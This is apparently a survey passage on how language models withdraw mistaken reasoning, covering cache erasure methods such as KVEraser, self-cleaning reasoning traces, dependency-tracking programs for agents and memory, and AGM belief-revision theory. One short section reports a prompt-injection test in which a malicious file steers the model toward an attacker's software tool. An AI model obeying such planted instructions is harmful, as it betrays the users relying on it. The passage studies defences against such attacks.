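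The clearest evidence for the indirect route comes from Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*. They trained models to reason in blocks, summarise each block, and then delete the block's cache entries but keep the summary's. They then planted a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a small network to read its digits from the cached states of the summaries, whose text did not mention it. The network recovered 60–70% of the digits from that block's summary and 23–27% from the next summary, which could not attend to the block. Guessing would recover 10%. Accuracy was exactly at chance for a summary placed before the block, so the signal came from the deleted text.

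Cached states can also carry a fact well enough for the model to use it. *AbridgeKV* (2026) compresses each block into a few learned cache entries. Its model still recalled a planted four-digit value in 73% of cases after the block's own entries were gone, compared with 98% with the full cache.

### Four ways to erase a passage

Li and colleagues consider a passage erased if the model continues as if the passage had never appeared. They divide the context into the prefix p, the passage e and the suffix s, and compare several ways of removing e.

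| Operation | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | Nothing | Both routes | Reading the instruction |
| Delete the passage's cache entries | The direct route | Suffix states computed with the passage in view | Renumbering the positions of later tokens |
| Recompute everything after the passage | Both routes | The wording of the suffix | Grows with the length of the suffix |
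| Put learned entries in the passage's place (KVEraser) | The direct route, and much of the effect of the indirect one | The old suffix states, which the new entries offset | Grows with the length of the passage |

The only exact way to remove a mistake is to recompute every cached entry after it. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) says a cached state may stay only if it is independent of the deleted content, which in a transformer rules out every entry after the deletion. In each layer, the attention computation this takes is of the order |s|(|p| + |s|), where |p| and |s| are the numbers of tokens before and after the mistake. For KVEraser it is |e|(|p| + |e|), where |e| is the number of tokens in the mistake. Suppose a mistake of 100 tokens follows 1,000 tokens of sound reasoning, and the model has written 8,900 tokens since. Recomputation then takes about 8,900 × 9,900, or 88 million,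 units of work per layer, while KVEraser takes about 100 × 1,100, or 110,000.

KVEraser leaves the contaminated suffix alone and fills the slot that the passage occupied with new entries, which are meant to make up the difference between the suffix as it is and the suffix as it would have been. An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model, generates these entries from the prefix and the passage. During training, the model first answers a query u from a clean copy of the context, which gives a target answer a₁, …, a_N. Training then adjusts the adapter's weights φ to minimise

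L(φ) = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | C_φ, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where C_φ is the edited cache. The loss is low when the model, reading the edited cache, gives high probability to the answer it would have given without the passage. Nothing in the objective requires the edited cache to resemble the clean one, only that it should lead to the same answers.

In the first test, two sentences hidden among unrelated essays give different "magic numbers" for the same key. After the operation erases the earlier sentence, the model must report only the later number. In the second test, the operation erases a misleading extract inserted into a long document, and the model must answer a question about the document. The table gives the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got exactly right, as a range across six context lengths in the first test and three datasets in the second.

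| Operation | Hidden numbers | Document questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore | 5–51% | 33–64% |
| Deleting cache entries | 0–3% | 63–79% |
| Recomputing the first 15% of the suffix | 22–31% | 79–91% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 90–94% |
| Recomputing the whole suffix | 100% | 100% |

Full recomputation scores 100% by design, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading extract. The low scores for the instruction support the strict view of written corrections, at least when the correction only asks the model to disregard something.

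KVEraser's advantage is speed. With another model, Qwen3-8B, its running time rose by only 29.6% as the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, while full recomputation's rose 17.6-fold. In a third test, a malicious file contained an instruction to choose the wrong software tool. After KVEraser erased the file, the model chose correctly in 86 of 100 cases. In the other 14 it chose the attacker's tool, so the file still had some influence. Full recomputation did better but took 10.7 times as long.

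KVEraser is less ready for use on reasoning traces than these scores suggest. It relies on something else to locate the mistake, and Li and colleagues tested it only on erasing one continuous passage at a time. A model that withdrew S1, S2 and S5 but kept S3 and S4 would need to erase two separate passages.

### Models that clear out their own reasoning

Other systems let the model decide what to delete as it works. *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Free()LM, a model that alternates between reasoning and cleaning. After every 5,000 tokens, the model stops and switches on an adapter, then rereads the trace and lists passages to delete. It identifies each passage by its opening and closing words, so it needs only a few tokens to mark a long one. A program deletes the passages, the adapter switches off, and the model resumes from the shortened trace.

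No existing data showed which passages a model can do without, so Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose about 8,000 deletions in solution traces for mathematics problems. For each proposal, a model continued eight times from the original trace and eight times from the shortened one. They kept the proposal only if the shortened trace led to right answers at least as often as the original, which left 6,648 training examples.

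Averaged over six hard benchmarks, cleaning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 44.2% to 48.1% and shortened its responses by 21%. Prompting a model to choose the deletions, without this training, gained only about 1.5 points. Free()LM raised the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points. On questions where that model had originally written more than 80,000 tokens, cleaning raised its accuracy from zero to either about 50% or 28%, as the paper gives both numbers. There were few such questions, and they were selected for a bad first run, so a second attempt without cleaning might also have solved some of them. Cleaning made each question take 56% longer, largely because the model had to reprocess its trace after each cut.

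The prompt used to create the training examples lists corrected errors among the things to delete, so Free()LM removes some mistakes. But its filter checks only final answers, so a deletion that removed S1 and kept the £618 could pass if the verdict on the budget was still right.

*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) introduces thought registers, which let a model delete earlier steps as it writes. The model begins each step with one of a fixed set of special tokens, 16 in the main experiments, and each token names a register that holds one step. When the model reuses a register, the program drops the old step's cache entries. To create training examples, another model marked which steps relied on which, and an algorithm freed a register once no later step needed its contents. Reinforcement learning then rewarded right answers and penalised a large cache.

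On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US school students, a 4-billion-parameter model with thought registers got 20.8% of the answers right, compared with 14.4% for a model that kept everything, and used less than half the cache. However, the comparison model was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the registers may not account for the whole improvement. The erasure is also incomplete. The program does not recompute the states that came after a dropped step, and it frees memory in pages of 64 tokens, so parts of the dropped step stay visible if they share a page with a step the model kept.

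More importantly for retraction, reusing a register deletes a step once the model no longer needs it, whether or not the step was right. In the hall example, no remaining step uses S1 once the model has worked out the £510. Reusing its register would delete the 170 but keep the figure that came from it. If the tile shop then quoted £540, the model would have lost the line it most needed to check.

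### Why the findings on cache deletion conflict

After a cut, Free()LM can resume either by recomputing the states of everything after the deleted text or by deleting that text's entries and shifting the rest into place. Zheng and colleagues report "nearly identical performance" from the two methods in pilot experiments on smaller models, though they give no figures. But in Li and colleagues' tests, the second method scored 0–3% on hidden numbers.

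Free()LM learns from deletions that did not make right answers less likely, so it tends to remove text the model doesn't need. If a passage has little effect while it is present, the traces it leaves in later states should have little effect too. In two of their tests, by contrast, Li and colleagues deleted only passages that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. After cache deletion, 51% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to document questions relied on the erased extract, and 74% of its wrong tool choices were the attacker's.

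Kontonis and colleagues provide a further check, because their models drop every block, including important ones. When they recomputed the summaries' states without the blocks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, although the text of the summaries was the same. Here the blocks' leftover influence was useful, though part of the drop may have occurred because the model had trained with the original states rather than recomputed ones. Still, the result fits the idea that the choice between deleting and recomputing matters when the deleted text was influential.

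The hidden numbers do not fit this explanation. After cache deletion, Qwen3-8B usually gave the right number along with others that appeared in neither sentence. If the erased sentence had still been affecting the model, its number should have appeared too, as it often did when the model was only told to ignore the sentence. Deletion seems to have disrupted how the model read the rest of the cache, perhaps because the remaining states no longer matched the context around them. The scoring was also strict, since one extra number made an answer wrong, whereas a model in the middle of a long trace has thousands of tokens in which to recover.

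So the difference between redundant and influential text explains much of the conflict, but not the most dramatic failure. The results from influential text apply to retraction, because a mistake that later conclusions depend on has shaped the text after it. The pilot result from Free()LM is therefore a poor reason to skip recomputation when the deleted text is an error.

### Memory built for exact deletion

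Exact deletion takes a lot of computation because a transformer's encoding of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, avoid this with an architecture called SMem, which divides the context into blocks of 64 tokens and encodes each block separately. The part of the model that generates text attends to its current block and to the stored encodings of earlier ones. Since no stored encoding depends on another block, deleting one leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. This follows from the architecture, so it holds regardless of what the model learns.

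Wang and Liu checked this by planting a key and a value in one block and asking for the value later. Before the block was deleted, the models retrieved the value in 3% to 82% of trials. Afterwards, they retrieved it in at most 0.3% of trials in all 40 conditions. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed the original retrieval rate by less than four percentage points. In the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, deleting a block from a very long context and then continuing took about an eighth of a second. A comparable transformer took 14 to 30 seconds to recompute everything after the deleted block.

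This approach requires training a new model from scratch, so it cannot help existing ones. At predicting ordinary text, SMem was between 4.7% better and 2.8% worse than a transformer of the same size that marks positions the same way. A transformer with rotary positions, which Qwen3-8B uses, beat SMem by 7.4–8.5%. The models were trained on contexts of only 1,024 tokens, far shorter than many reasoning traces.

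### Conclusions that remain in the text

Even exact deletion does not rewrite the sentences that follow the mistake. This did not matter in the tests of KVEraser, where the surrounding documents existed before anyone inserted the misleading extract. In a reasoning trace, however, the model wrote the later sentences after reading the mistake. If a program erases S1 and recomputes the encoding of everything after it, the next line still falsely puts the tiles at £510, and the line that explained where that figure came from is gone.

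Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows the same problem in chat assistants. A user says that they live in Paris and later asks the assistant to forget it. Deleting the messages that mention Paris is not enough, because later replies still allow a reader to work out the city. Ohrimenko's rule is to delete a message m along with every reply that the model wrote with m in its context, every reply that it wrote with one of those in its context, and so on:

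Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context.

In an ordinary trace, the model writes each step with all the earlier ones in context, so applying the rule to S1 would delete S2 to S6, including the perimeter and the skirting. This retracts too much, just as cutting the trace at the mistake does. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by showing the model only the few earlier messages most relevant to each request and recording which ones it used. In one worked example, deleting the first message removes three replies and keeps a fourth. A reasoning model could do the same, but it might then miss an earlier result it needs.

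Erasure can also cause the model to repeat what was deleted, so Pyligent leaves a summary of each abandoned branch. Zheng and colleagues observed a harmless case in which Gemini deleted a useful set-up with coordinates and the reasoning model immediately wrote it out again. In the hall example, a note that the area is not 170 would help prevent the model from repeating the slip, but it would also put the 170 back into the context.

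*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) offers some evidence that leaving a mistake in the model's context need not do much harm. The paper describes a program that checks equations while a model writes. When an equation fails the check, the program discards everything the model wrote after it, but keeps the wrong equation and adds a note that the two sides are unequal, usually with their values. Across three models, accuracy on symbolic mathematics rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points overall, and by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the program found an error.

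These results count against the claim that a written correction can never work while the mistake is still visible. The note gave the model a specific reason to reject the equation, unlike a bare instruction to ignore a passage. It also came almost immediately, with the program discarding fewer than 16 tokens per answer on average, so the model had built little or nothing on the error. Elimelech and colleagues did not try removing the wrong equation in addition to adding the note, so we don't know whether that would have helped further. They also did not test a case like the slip in S1, where the model discovers the error only after it has written the £618.

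## A separate program that tracks dependencies

Erasing only S1 leaves the £510 and the £618 in the text, and erasing everything written after S1 loses the £108. Avoiding both problems requires keeping the third column of the hall table, which lists what each step depends on. A truth maintenance system can do that, but only if somebody reports every inference to it. A language model makes the reporting more practical because it can read a sentence of prose and identify the premises behind it.

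The best argument for dividing the work is that dependencies are easier to record when a conclusion is drawn than to work out later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, observe that a conclusion is derived from nearby information, but the information that invalidates it can appear far away. When a model writes that the tiles cost £510, the area and the unit price are both in view, so it is easy to say where the figure came from. Thousands of tokens later, the model may learn that the area is wrong from a passage that never mentions tiles. If a program stored the link between the area and the cost when the cost was calculated, it can now follow that link. A model that relies on its own prose has to work out the link again from lines that are far apart.

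Dividing the work this way also limits what anyone has to trust. Checking the network itself is infeasible. He and colleagues cite a proof that, even for a simplified kind of transformer, deciding whether it accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder than any problem discussed so far. Checking whether a claim's recorded premises still stand only requires following links in a graph. The language model can still misread a sentence, but once a link is recorded, the program keeps it.

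### Eight operations on a dependency map

Grounded Continuation, a system by He and colleagues, works on long conversations. After each utterance, a language model called the Interpreter sorts the content into one or more of eight operations and names the records involved. A deterministic program then applies the operations.

| Operation | What the speaker does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
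| Observe | States a fact | Creates an active record with no supports |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation or conclusion | Creates an active record and lists its supports |
| Support | Gives evidence for an existing claim | Adds the evidence to the claim's list of supports |
| Undermine | Gives evidence against a claim | Records an attack and marks an active claim as weakened |
| Revise | Retracts or contradicts a claim | Marks the claim as abandoned |
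| Expand-awareness | Raises a possibility nobody had considered | Adds the proposition without committing anyone to it |
| Resolve | Settles a claim or makes a decision | Marks the claim as resolved |
| Question | Asks something | Queues the question |

The dependency map has four parts. The first is a ranking of possible worlds for each speaker, much like the rankings in AGM theory. The second lists the claims, their labels and which claims attack which, and the third lists who has publicly committed to what. The fourth gives the set Dep(α) of records that support each record α.

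To check whether a claim is grounded, the program visits the claim's record, that record's supports, their supports, and so on. The claim is grounded if every record visited is labeled active or resolved. A claim with no record counts as ungrounded.

To find what a withdrawal affects, the program follows the links the other way. If β is the withdrawn record, it computes

X₀ = {α : β ∈ Dep(α)},

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ {α : Dep(α) contains a member of Xₖ},

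and stops when the set no longer grows. The query reports these records without changing their labels.

He and his colleagues prove that the check accepts a claim exactly when everything it rests on in the map is in good standing, and that the affected set contains exactly the records with a chain of links back to β. No record in good standing is under attack, because every operation that records an attack also demotes its target and no operation promotes it again. What remains after a withdrawal is therefore free of recorded conflicts. Running the check and finding the affected set each take time linear in the number of records and links.

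These results assume that the Interpreter has matched each claim to the right record and that every operation meets its preconditions. For example, a speaker can resolve a claim only if nothing on record attacks it. The bounds on update time also assume at most twelve speakers, no cycles among the attacks, and an explicit, finite list of possible worlds. Listing the worlds would be a problem for a long reasoning trace, as it is for exact AGM revision, and the paper's largest worked example has only 15 propositions. But the two queries don't use the worlds, so a version for reasoning traces could probably leave them out.

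### The hall example and alternative support

Suppose the Interpreter records the measurements, prices and quote as observations, and the six steps as conclusions with the supports listed in the hall table. The model then redoes the multiplication and writes that the area is not 170. The Interpreter reports a Revise, and the program marks S1 as abandoned. The affected set starts with S2, then expands to include S5 and then S6. The program leaves the perimeter and the skirting unchanged.

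S6 should also survive because the quote supports it, but whether it does depends on how the Interpreter recorded it. If S6 is one record with Dep(S6) = {S5, Q}, the program flags it, and the check marks it ungrounded because the walk passes through S5 and S2 to the abandoned S1. If two records make the same claim, one depending on S5 and the other on Q, the program flags only the first. The system allows this because it keeps records with different identifiers separate even when they make the same claim.

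The £510 has conjunctive support, because it needs both the area and the unit price. S6 has alternative support, because either the total or the quote is enough. A single list of supports cannot express this difference, and the program reads every list as conjunctive. The Support operation adds new evidence to the existing list, so extra evidence can make a claim more fragile. If the model first derives S6 from the total and later notes that the quote also guarantees it, both reasons will probably end up in one list, and the program will treat S6 as unsupported if either fails.

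The same thing can happen in one of the paper's worked examples, where a team decides how to add live collaboration to a document editor. The record for the chosen design lists four points in its favour, including offline editing and a good fit with the team's existing servers. If the team withdrew the point about offline editing, the design would become ungrounded, even though the other three points would still stand. The damage is limited because a flag only prompts people to reconsider the design.

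Splitting a claim into two records solves the problem only for that claim. Suppose another step, S7, concludes from S6 that the client can sign the contract. If S7 cites both records for S6, the program flags S7 when either one loses support. If S7 cites only one, the other doesn't count as support for it. For the program to flag S7 correctly in every case, S7 needs two records, and that number doubles with each additional split claim it depends on, much as the labels in de Kleer's system grow. Doyle's nodes avoid this doubling. The abstract's claim that the program flags "exactly the conclusions that lose support" is therefore true only when every support on a list is necessary.

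The program is also worse than Doyle's at restoring retracted conclusions. It never reinstates an abandoned record, so a renewed claim needs a new one. If the model decides that the area was 170 after all, it has to make a new record for that claim. S2 still lists the old S1 among its supports, so the model also has to make new records for S2 and S5.

### Results with supplied and extracted updates

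He and colleagues tested five models for answering the questions, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o. In one version of the system, the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form, and in the other, GPT-4o acted as the Interpreter and extracted them from raw text. A retrieval baseline instead gave the answering model the statements most similar to the question.

ReviseQA asks a model to re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven edits to its premises. GPT-4o got all seven answers right in 16.1% of scenarios when it read the raw context, 24.2% with retrieval, and 34.8% with the program and supplied updates. Even when the program provides the right premises, the model can still make mistakes in reasoning from them.

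In a second benchmark, the system receives a stream of thousands of numbered facts, 35–40% of which are later replaced, and has to give the current values. GPT-4o-mini's results show two sources of the improvement separately.

| What GPT-4o-mini reads | Questions needing one fact | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|
| The stream itself | 39.5% | 5.2% |
| The 50 most similar facts | 70.8% | 6.5% |
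| The 50 most similar facts that still stand | 98.0% | 22.8% |
| Standing facts linked to the question | 97.0% | 71.5% |

Hiding replaced facts accounts for the whole gain on the simple questions, and following links accounts for most of the gain on the harder ones. But none of the facts in the stream depends on another, so this benchmark does not test what happens to a conclusion when the fact it was drawn from is replaced.

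Extracting the updates changed scores by at most 2.3 percentage points on ReviseQA at the two depths compared and by at most 1.5 on the stream of facts. But each change in both benchmarks appears in plain sentences, which makes extraction easier than it would be in a reasoning trace. A third benchmark, made up of long, open-ended conversations, provides no structured updates, so only the version that extracts them could run. It scored 0.249 on questions where someone had revised a relevant premise, compared with 0.202 for retrieval. On questions where every premise still held, the two scored about the same, at 0.347 and 0.353.

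The test closest to retraction used 64 scenarios from medical and financial case files, with the dependencies supplied. A program that followed the links all the way found the exact set of affected steps in all 64, while looking only one link back did so in 13. GPT-4o did almost as well as the full program. It was exact in all 64 when given only the relevant chain, and in 61 when given the full 51,000-token record of a case, with one extra step in each of the other three. So a model released in 2024 can usually follow the links once somebody has written them down. The program runs in under a millionth of a second, while a call to GPT-4o with the full record costs about 13 cents. The scenarios count any step with a path to the withdrawn one as affected, so they can't test whether a method keeps steps that still have other support.

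Recording the dependencies uses the most tokens. The Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to process a stream of 6,000, about sixteen times as many. The shorter prompts saved that many tokens after 16 questions about the same stream. A reasoning trace usually serves one answer, so tracking its dependencies would be worthwhile only if recording them took fewer tokens or a mistake would be serious enough to justify the extra tokens.

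### DeepRewind: blocking commitments and rolling them back

Abaskohi and colleagues designed DeepRewind for agents that research questions on the web. It tries to stop an agent from building on a shaky claim, which Grounded Continuation does not do, and to repair the damage afterwards. It runs on top of Open Deep Research, an existing open-source agent, and leaves the agent's searching and writing unchanged.

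The system represents the state of the research as a graph with eight types of node: sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and fragments of the draft report. The links have types too, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". Before the agent accepts a commitment, GPT-4o acts as a "world model" and predicts how accepting it would change the graph. The system then calculates a risk of irreversibility,

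IRR = (κ + λ + γ) / 3.

Here κ is how far the commitment would narrow the competing hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence on the claim that contradicts it, and γ is the cost of recovery. All three lie between 0 and 1, and γ reaches 1 once seven later items would depend on the commitment. The agent may commit only if

IRR × (1 − TC) ≤ 0.35,

where TC, for trigger coverage, is the estimated chance that later research will expose a contradiction. Suppose κ is 0.9, λ is 0.3 and γ is 1, so that IRR is 0.73. With TC at its default of 0.5, the product is 0.37 and the system blocks the commitment. If the agent has already planned searches that raise TC to 0.7, the product falls to 0.22 and the commitment goes through. The rule thus tolerates a commitment that would be hard to undo if the agent is likely to find out soon that it was wrong. It always blocks a claim with substantial evidence on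 both sides and a belief score near the middle.

After the system commits to a claim, a monitor checks incoming evidence. It triggers a rollback when a sufficiently reliable source contradicts the claim strongly enough and the system's belief in the claim has dropped below 0.5. The rollback retracts the commitment and any justification used only for it, marks dependent plans and drafts as stale, and keeps findings that have independent support. S6 needs this treatment, which requires no further calls to a language model.

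DeepRewind raised recall by an average of 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1 points across four underlying models and two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Recall here is the share of reference findings that the agent's report contained. The highest recall was with GPT-5.4 on one benchmark, where it rose from 36.5% to 40.3%. DeepRewind made 4.8 world-model calls per task and added 6.5% to the input tokens, 4.2% to the output tokens and 14% to the running time.

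An ablation with GPT-4o as the research agent separates the effects of blocking and rollback.

| Version | Recall on DRBench | Recall on LiveDRBench | Accepted commitments later invalidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research alone | 16.2% | 13.8% | 31.7% |
| With rollback only | 17.8% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| With blocking only | 19.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| With both | 19.6% | 17.1% | 13.1% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the full system raised recall by 3.35 points. Blocking alone raised it by 2.75 points, or 82% of the full gain, and rollback alone by 1.6 points, or 48%. The shares add up to more than 100% because blocking prevents some of the commitments that rollback would otherwise undo. Adding rollback to a system that already blocks added only 0.6 points, about as much as the scores varied between runs. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing bad commitments rather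 than retracting them. Abaskohi and colleagues did not compare their selective rollback with one that discards everything after the bad commitment, so the experiment does not show how much the selectivity contributes.

The world model is the least tested part. Abaskohi and colleagues did not check its predictions, because neither benchmark records how a commitment would have changed the research. Replacing GPT-4o with each of three other models in this role kept DRBench recall between 18.8% and 20.1%, so the system does not depend heavily on one model, but the world model's predictions could still be poor. The rate of invalidated commitments uses the same evidence thresholds as the monitor, so an error in judging a source could distort both. When the graph lacked a link, the rollback sometimes under-retracted, leaving a dependent item in place.

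### Memory that outlasts its reasons

An agent that works for weeks faces the same problem in its stored memories. It could throw them all out after any failure, which requires no record of dependencies but wastes work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the waste in a small example where two projects feed a joint release. One project may be finished, and the other has an audit receipt that turns out to be invalid. Correcting only the receipt leads to the right plan every time. Resetting both projects also fixes the audit, but it repeats the first project's work if that work was already done.

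Wang and colleagues describe a memory system called Tether and provide measurements for this comparison. Tether's agent publishes software packages and other objects, and remembers which ones have passed verification. A library may pass because the model it uses passed, and that model may have passed because its signing key was valid. Weeks later, a security notice revokes the key without mentioning the model or the library. The agent's record that the library passed was true when stored, and no later message contradicts it.

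When Tether stores a verdict, the language model that writes the memory adds a field listing the exact versions the verdict rests on. Before showing a stored pass to the agent, the program follows these links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled, which signals the agent to check again. In simulated histories, an agent with the same memory but no links published 62% of the objects whose failure lay upstream. With Tether, it published 0.3%, while making 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Throwing out every verdict after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether, because the agent had to recheck nearly every unaffected object.

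This is good evidence for selective withdrawal, but the domain suits it because all support in these histories is conjunctive: an object passes only if everything it rests on passes. The results also depend on complete links. When Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 10.5% of the objects that were failing because of something upstream. When a conversation stated a dependency in a different session from the verdict, the writer missed more links, and the share of these failing objects that the agent published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Spurious links were less harmful, since under the main instructions they led only to needless checks.

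*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice between believed and withdrawn with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. The type of link between two memories determines how a change to one affects the other. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes superseded. A claim that the address supported then needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. The states affect how highly the system ranks each memory when it answers a question.

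On a benchmark of 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. But human annotators supplied the links, and following them contributed little to this result. Without following the links, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Most of its advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Each test case held only six old memories, so the answering model usually had the new fact alongside the old ones and could infer the consequences itself.

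*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the plan. TRACE looks for broken links when the agent returns, whereas Tether records links in advance. It first removes memories that a later update explicitly replaces. A language model then searches for events that might have undermined a memory without mentioning it, such as a change of destination that makes a train recommendation useless. A second step verifies each suspected case. The remaining memories must also pass checks on permission, date, relevance and origin before they enter a signed summary that the agent may act on.

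In one setting, TRACE made 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information available and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. Starting again with an empty memory rejects all the invalid information but loses all the valid information too. On a benchmark of unstated changes, TRACE scored 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than the best comparison method in the main tests, using about 2.3 times as many tokens. It had no consistent advantage when updates explicitly named what they replaced. CUPMem, which works out the consequences of new information as it arrives, scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% in a smaller test but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. As with Tether, finding dependencies early improved the results, although here it used more tokens.

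### Why withdrawn records stay on file

None of these systems needs to delete a record to withdraw it. One reason to keep the record is that the program needs it to find what depended on it. Suppose Grounded Continuation deleted S1 and every link to it. The only support left for the £510 would be the tile price, which is still valid, so the check would pass a figure calculated from the wrong area.

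People also ask about the past, and an old address is the right answer to "Where did I live last year?" even though it is a poor basis for recommending a restaurant. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PACMI answered all such questions correctly, while a system that rewrote old memories in place answered 42% correctly. The reason for a withdrawal can matter as much as the old value. In the document editor example, the team rejected two designs because they would take longer than six weeks to build. With that reason on record, the team can tell that the designs deserve another look if the deadline moves, but not if some other assumption changes.

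A withdrawal may itself be a mistake. Tether rechecks whether a verdict still stands each time the agent reads it and never overwrites the stored value, so a withdrawn verdict can return if its support is restored. When Wang and colleagues tried saving each withdrawal permanently, the share of upstream failures that the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model writing later memories treated the altered verdicts as if someone had stated them, and then left more of the failed objects marked as passing.

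A program can keep a record of a mistake where the model won't read it. Under the policy Xiong and colleagues call "functional forgetting", a rejected memory may stay in an archive for auditors, but the returning agent cannot use it as a premise. The archive can hold the 170 and its links while the model's context holds only the corrected area. This is simplest for agents that start each task with a fresh prompt, because a program can choose what goes into the prompt. Within a single trace, the wrong figures are already in the model's context, so the program would also have to erase them.

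## Do the formal theories cover a mistake in one's own inference?

AGM theory describes how a reasoner should revise its beliefs when it receives new information, such as the tile shop's £540 quote. It assumes that the reasoner already believes everything its beliefs imply, so it cannot represent the correction in S1, where the model redoes the multiplication and gets 180, a result that already followed from the measurements. A truth maintenance system can represent this correction because it does not make that assumption. The two approaches often lead to the same retractions, but they differ on whether belief revision covers a mistaken inference.

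### Revising by the correct area

Let m be "the hall measures 12 m by 15 m", a be "the area is 170 square metres" and d be "the area is 180 square metres". Suppose that logical consequence, Cn, includes arithmetic. The model believes m and a, notices its slip, and revises by d. In AGM terms, this is what happens:

1. Because m implies d, the belief set K contained d before the model noticed anything. The input is not new.
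2. K also contains a, and the hall cannot have both areas. K is therefore inconsistent and contains every sentence, including "the hall has a radiator" and its denial.
3. Revision keeps d, by the Success postulate, and ends the contradiction, by Consistency.
4. As in any revision that meets a conflict, the postulates do not settle what else survives.

The theory fails for the model at the fourth step because only one inconsistent belief set exists. A model that miscalculated the area and a model that miscalculated the perimeter therefore both hold it. If revision depends only on the belief set, both models must end up with the same beliefs after the same input, although only the first has good reason to keep the £108 for skirting. A ranking from outside the belief set could distinguish the models, but it would have to supply all the information the belief set has lost.

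If the model's discovery was the equation 12 × 15 = 180, the problem is worse. A reasoner with consistent beliefs already accepts every truth of arithmetic, so by Vacuity, revising by one of them changes nothing. And if Cn includes arithmetic, these truths are all logically equivalent, so by Extensionality, finding the slip must have the same effect as being told that 2 + 2 = 4.

Levi interprets K as a set of commitments, which explains this result. On this view, the model was committed to 180 as soon as it accepted the measurements, and writing 170 was a failure of performance. Finding the slip improves the model's performance but doesn't change its commitments. However, the £510 and the £618 are also failures of performance, and a theory of commitments provides no method for correcting them.

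A simpler solution is to leave arithmetic out of Cn. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, Cn need only include classical truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". "12 × 15 = 170" then becomes an ordinary sentence that could be true or false, like the claim about the area in the earlier examples.

Slips in truth-functional logic are still a problem. Suppose the model believes that if the quote is binding, the job costs under £700, and that the job does cost under £700. It concludes that the quote is binding. The conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't contradict anything, so K is consistent. When the model spots the fallacy, it has no sentence to revise by, because "this does not follow" is about its beliefs, not about the job. It could contract by the conclusion, but the theory gives it no reason to.

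### Reasoners with limited logic

One reply is that the trouble comes from idealising the reasoner, and that belief bases and weaker logics remove it. With a belief base, the reasoner can end a contradiction by consolidation, which removes some of the more dispensable sentences. In semi-revision, the reasoner adds the new sentence and then consolidates, which may remove that sentence. This suits a model that writes "wait, that should be 180", since the correction may itself be the mistake.

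A base still misdescribes the error. Its other beliefs follow from the basic ones by correct logic, which cannot get an area of 170 from the measurements. The 170 can therefore enter only as a basic belief, as if the model had read it off a plan. The base does not record that the 170 was supposed to follow from the measurements, so when the two conflict, it gives the model no reason to distrust the 170 more. Consolidation also assumes that the reasoner can detect every contradiction in its base, and a model that could do that would immediately find all its slips.

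In *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, Wassermann (2000) set out to build a theory for agents with finite memory and time. Wassermann's 1999 article of the same name, based on the same research, divides a belief state into the beliefs the agent holds explicitly and the propositions it is currently attending to. About half a dozen basic operations move propositions into, out of or between these two sets, or apply a single step of inference. AGM revision is a limiting case of this framework.

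This allows for the discovery in the hall example. The model can hold the measurements and the 170 without noticing a contradiction, attend to both, take the one step that yields 180, and then drop the 170. But according to the article, chains of these operations can also lead from any belief state to any other. If so, the operations alone rule nothing out. They equally permit a model to drop the measurements and keep the 170, so the norm for which to drop has to come from somewhere else.

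*Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, by Alechina, Jago and Logan, describes a more definite agent. Its working memory holds simple claims and denials, and its program holds rules of the form "if A₁, …, Aₙ, then B". It can reason only by applying a rule whose premises it holds, so it cannot, for example, conclude B from "if A then B" and "if not A then B". It counts as inconsistent only when its memory contains both a claim and that claim's denial. It may not have applied all its rules yet, so it can hold conflicting premises without having derived the contradiction.

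Each belief in the agent's memory carries a list of justifications. To contract by a belief, the agent deletes every justification that uses it as a premise, then deletes the justifications that support the belief itself. If the belief was an observation, no further step is needed. If a rule produced the belief, the agent also contracts by the rule's weakest premise, because otherwise the rule could produce the belief again. This takes time at most proportional to kr + n, where r is the number of rules, k is the largest number of premises in a rule and n is the number of beliefs. The operation satisfies every basic AGM postulate for contraction except Recovery.

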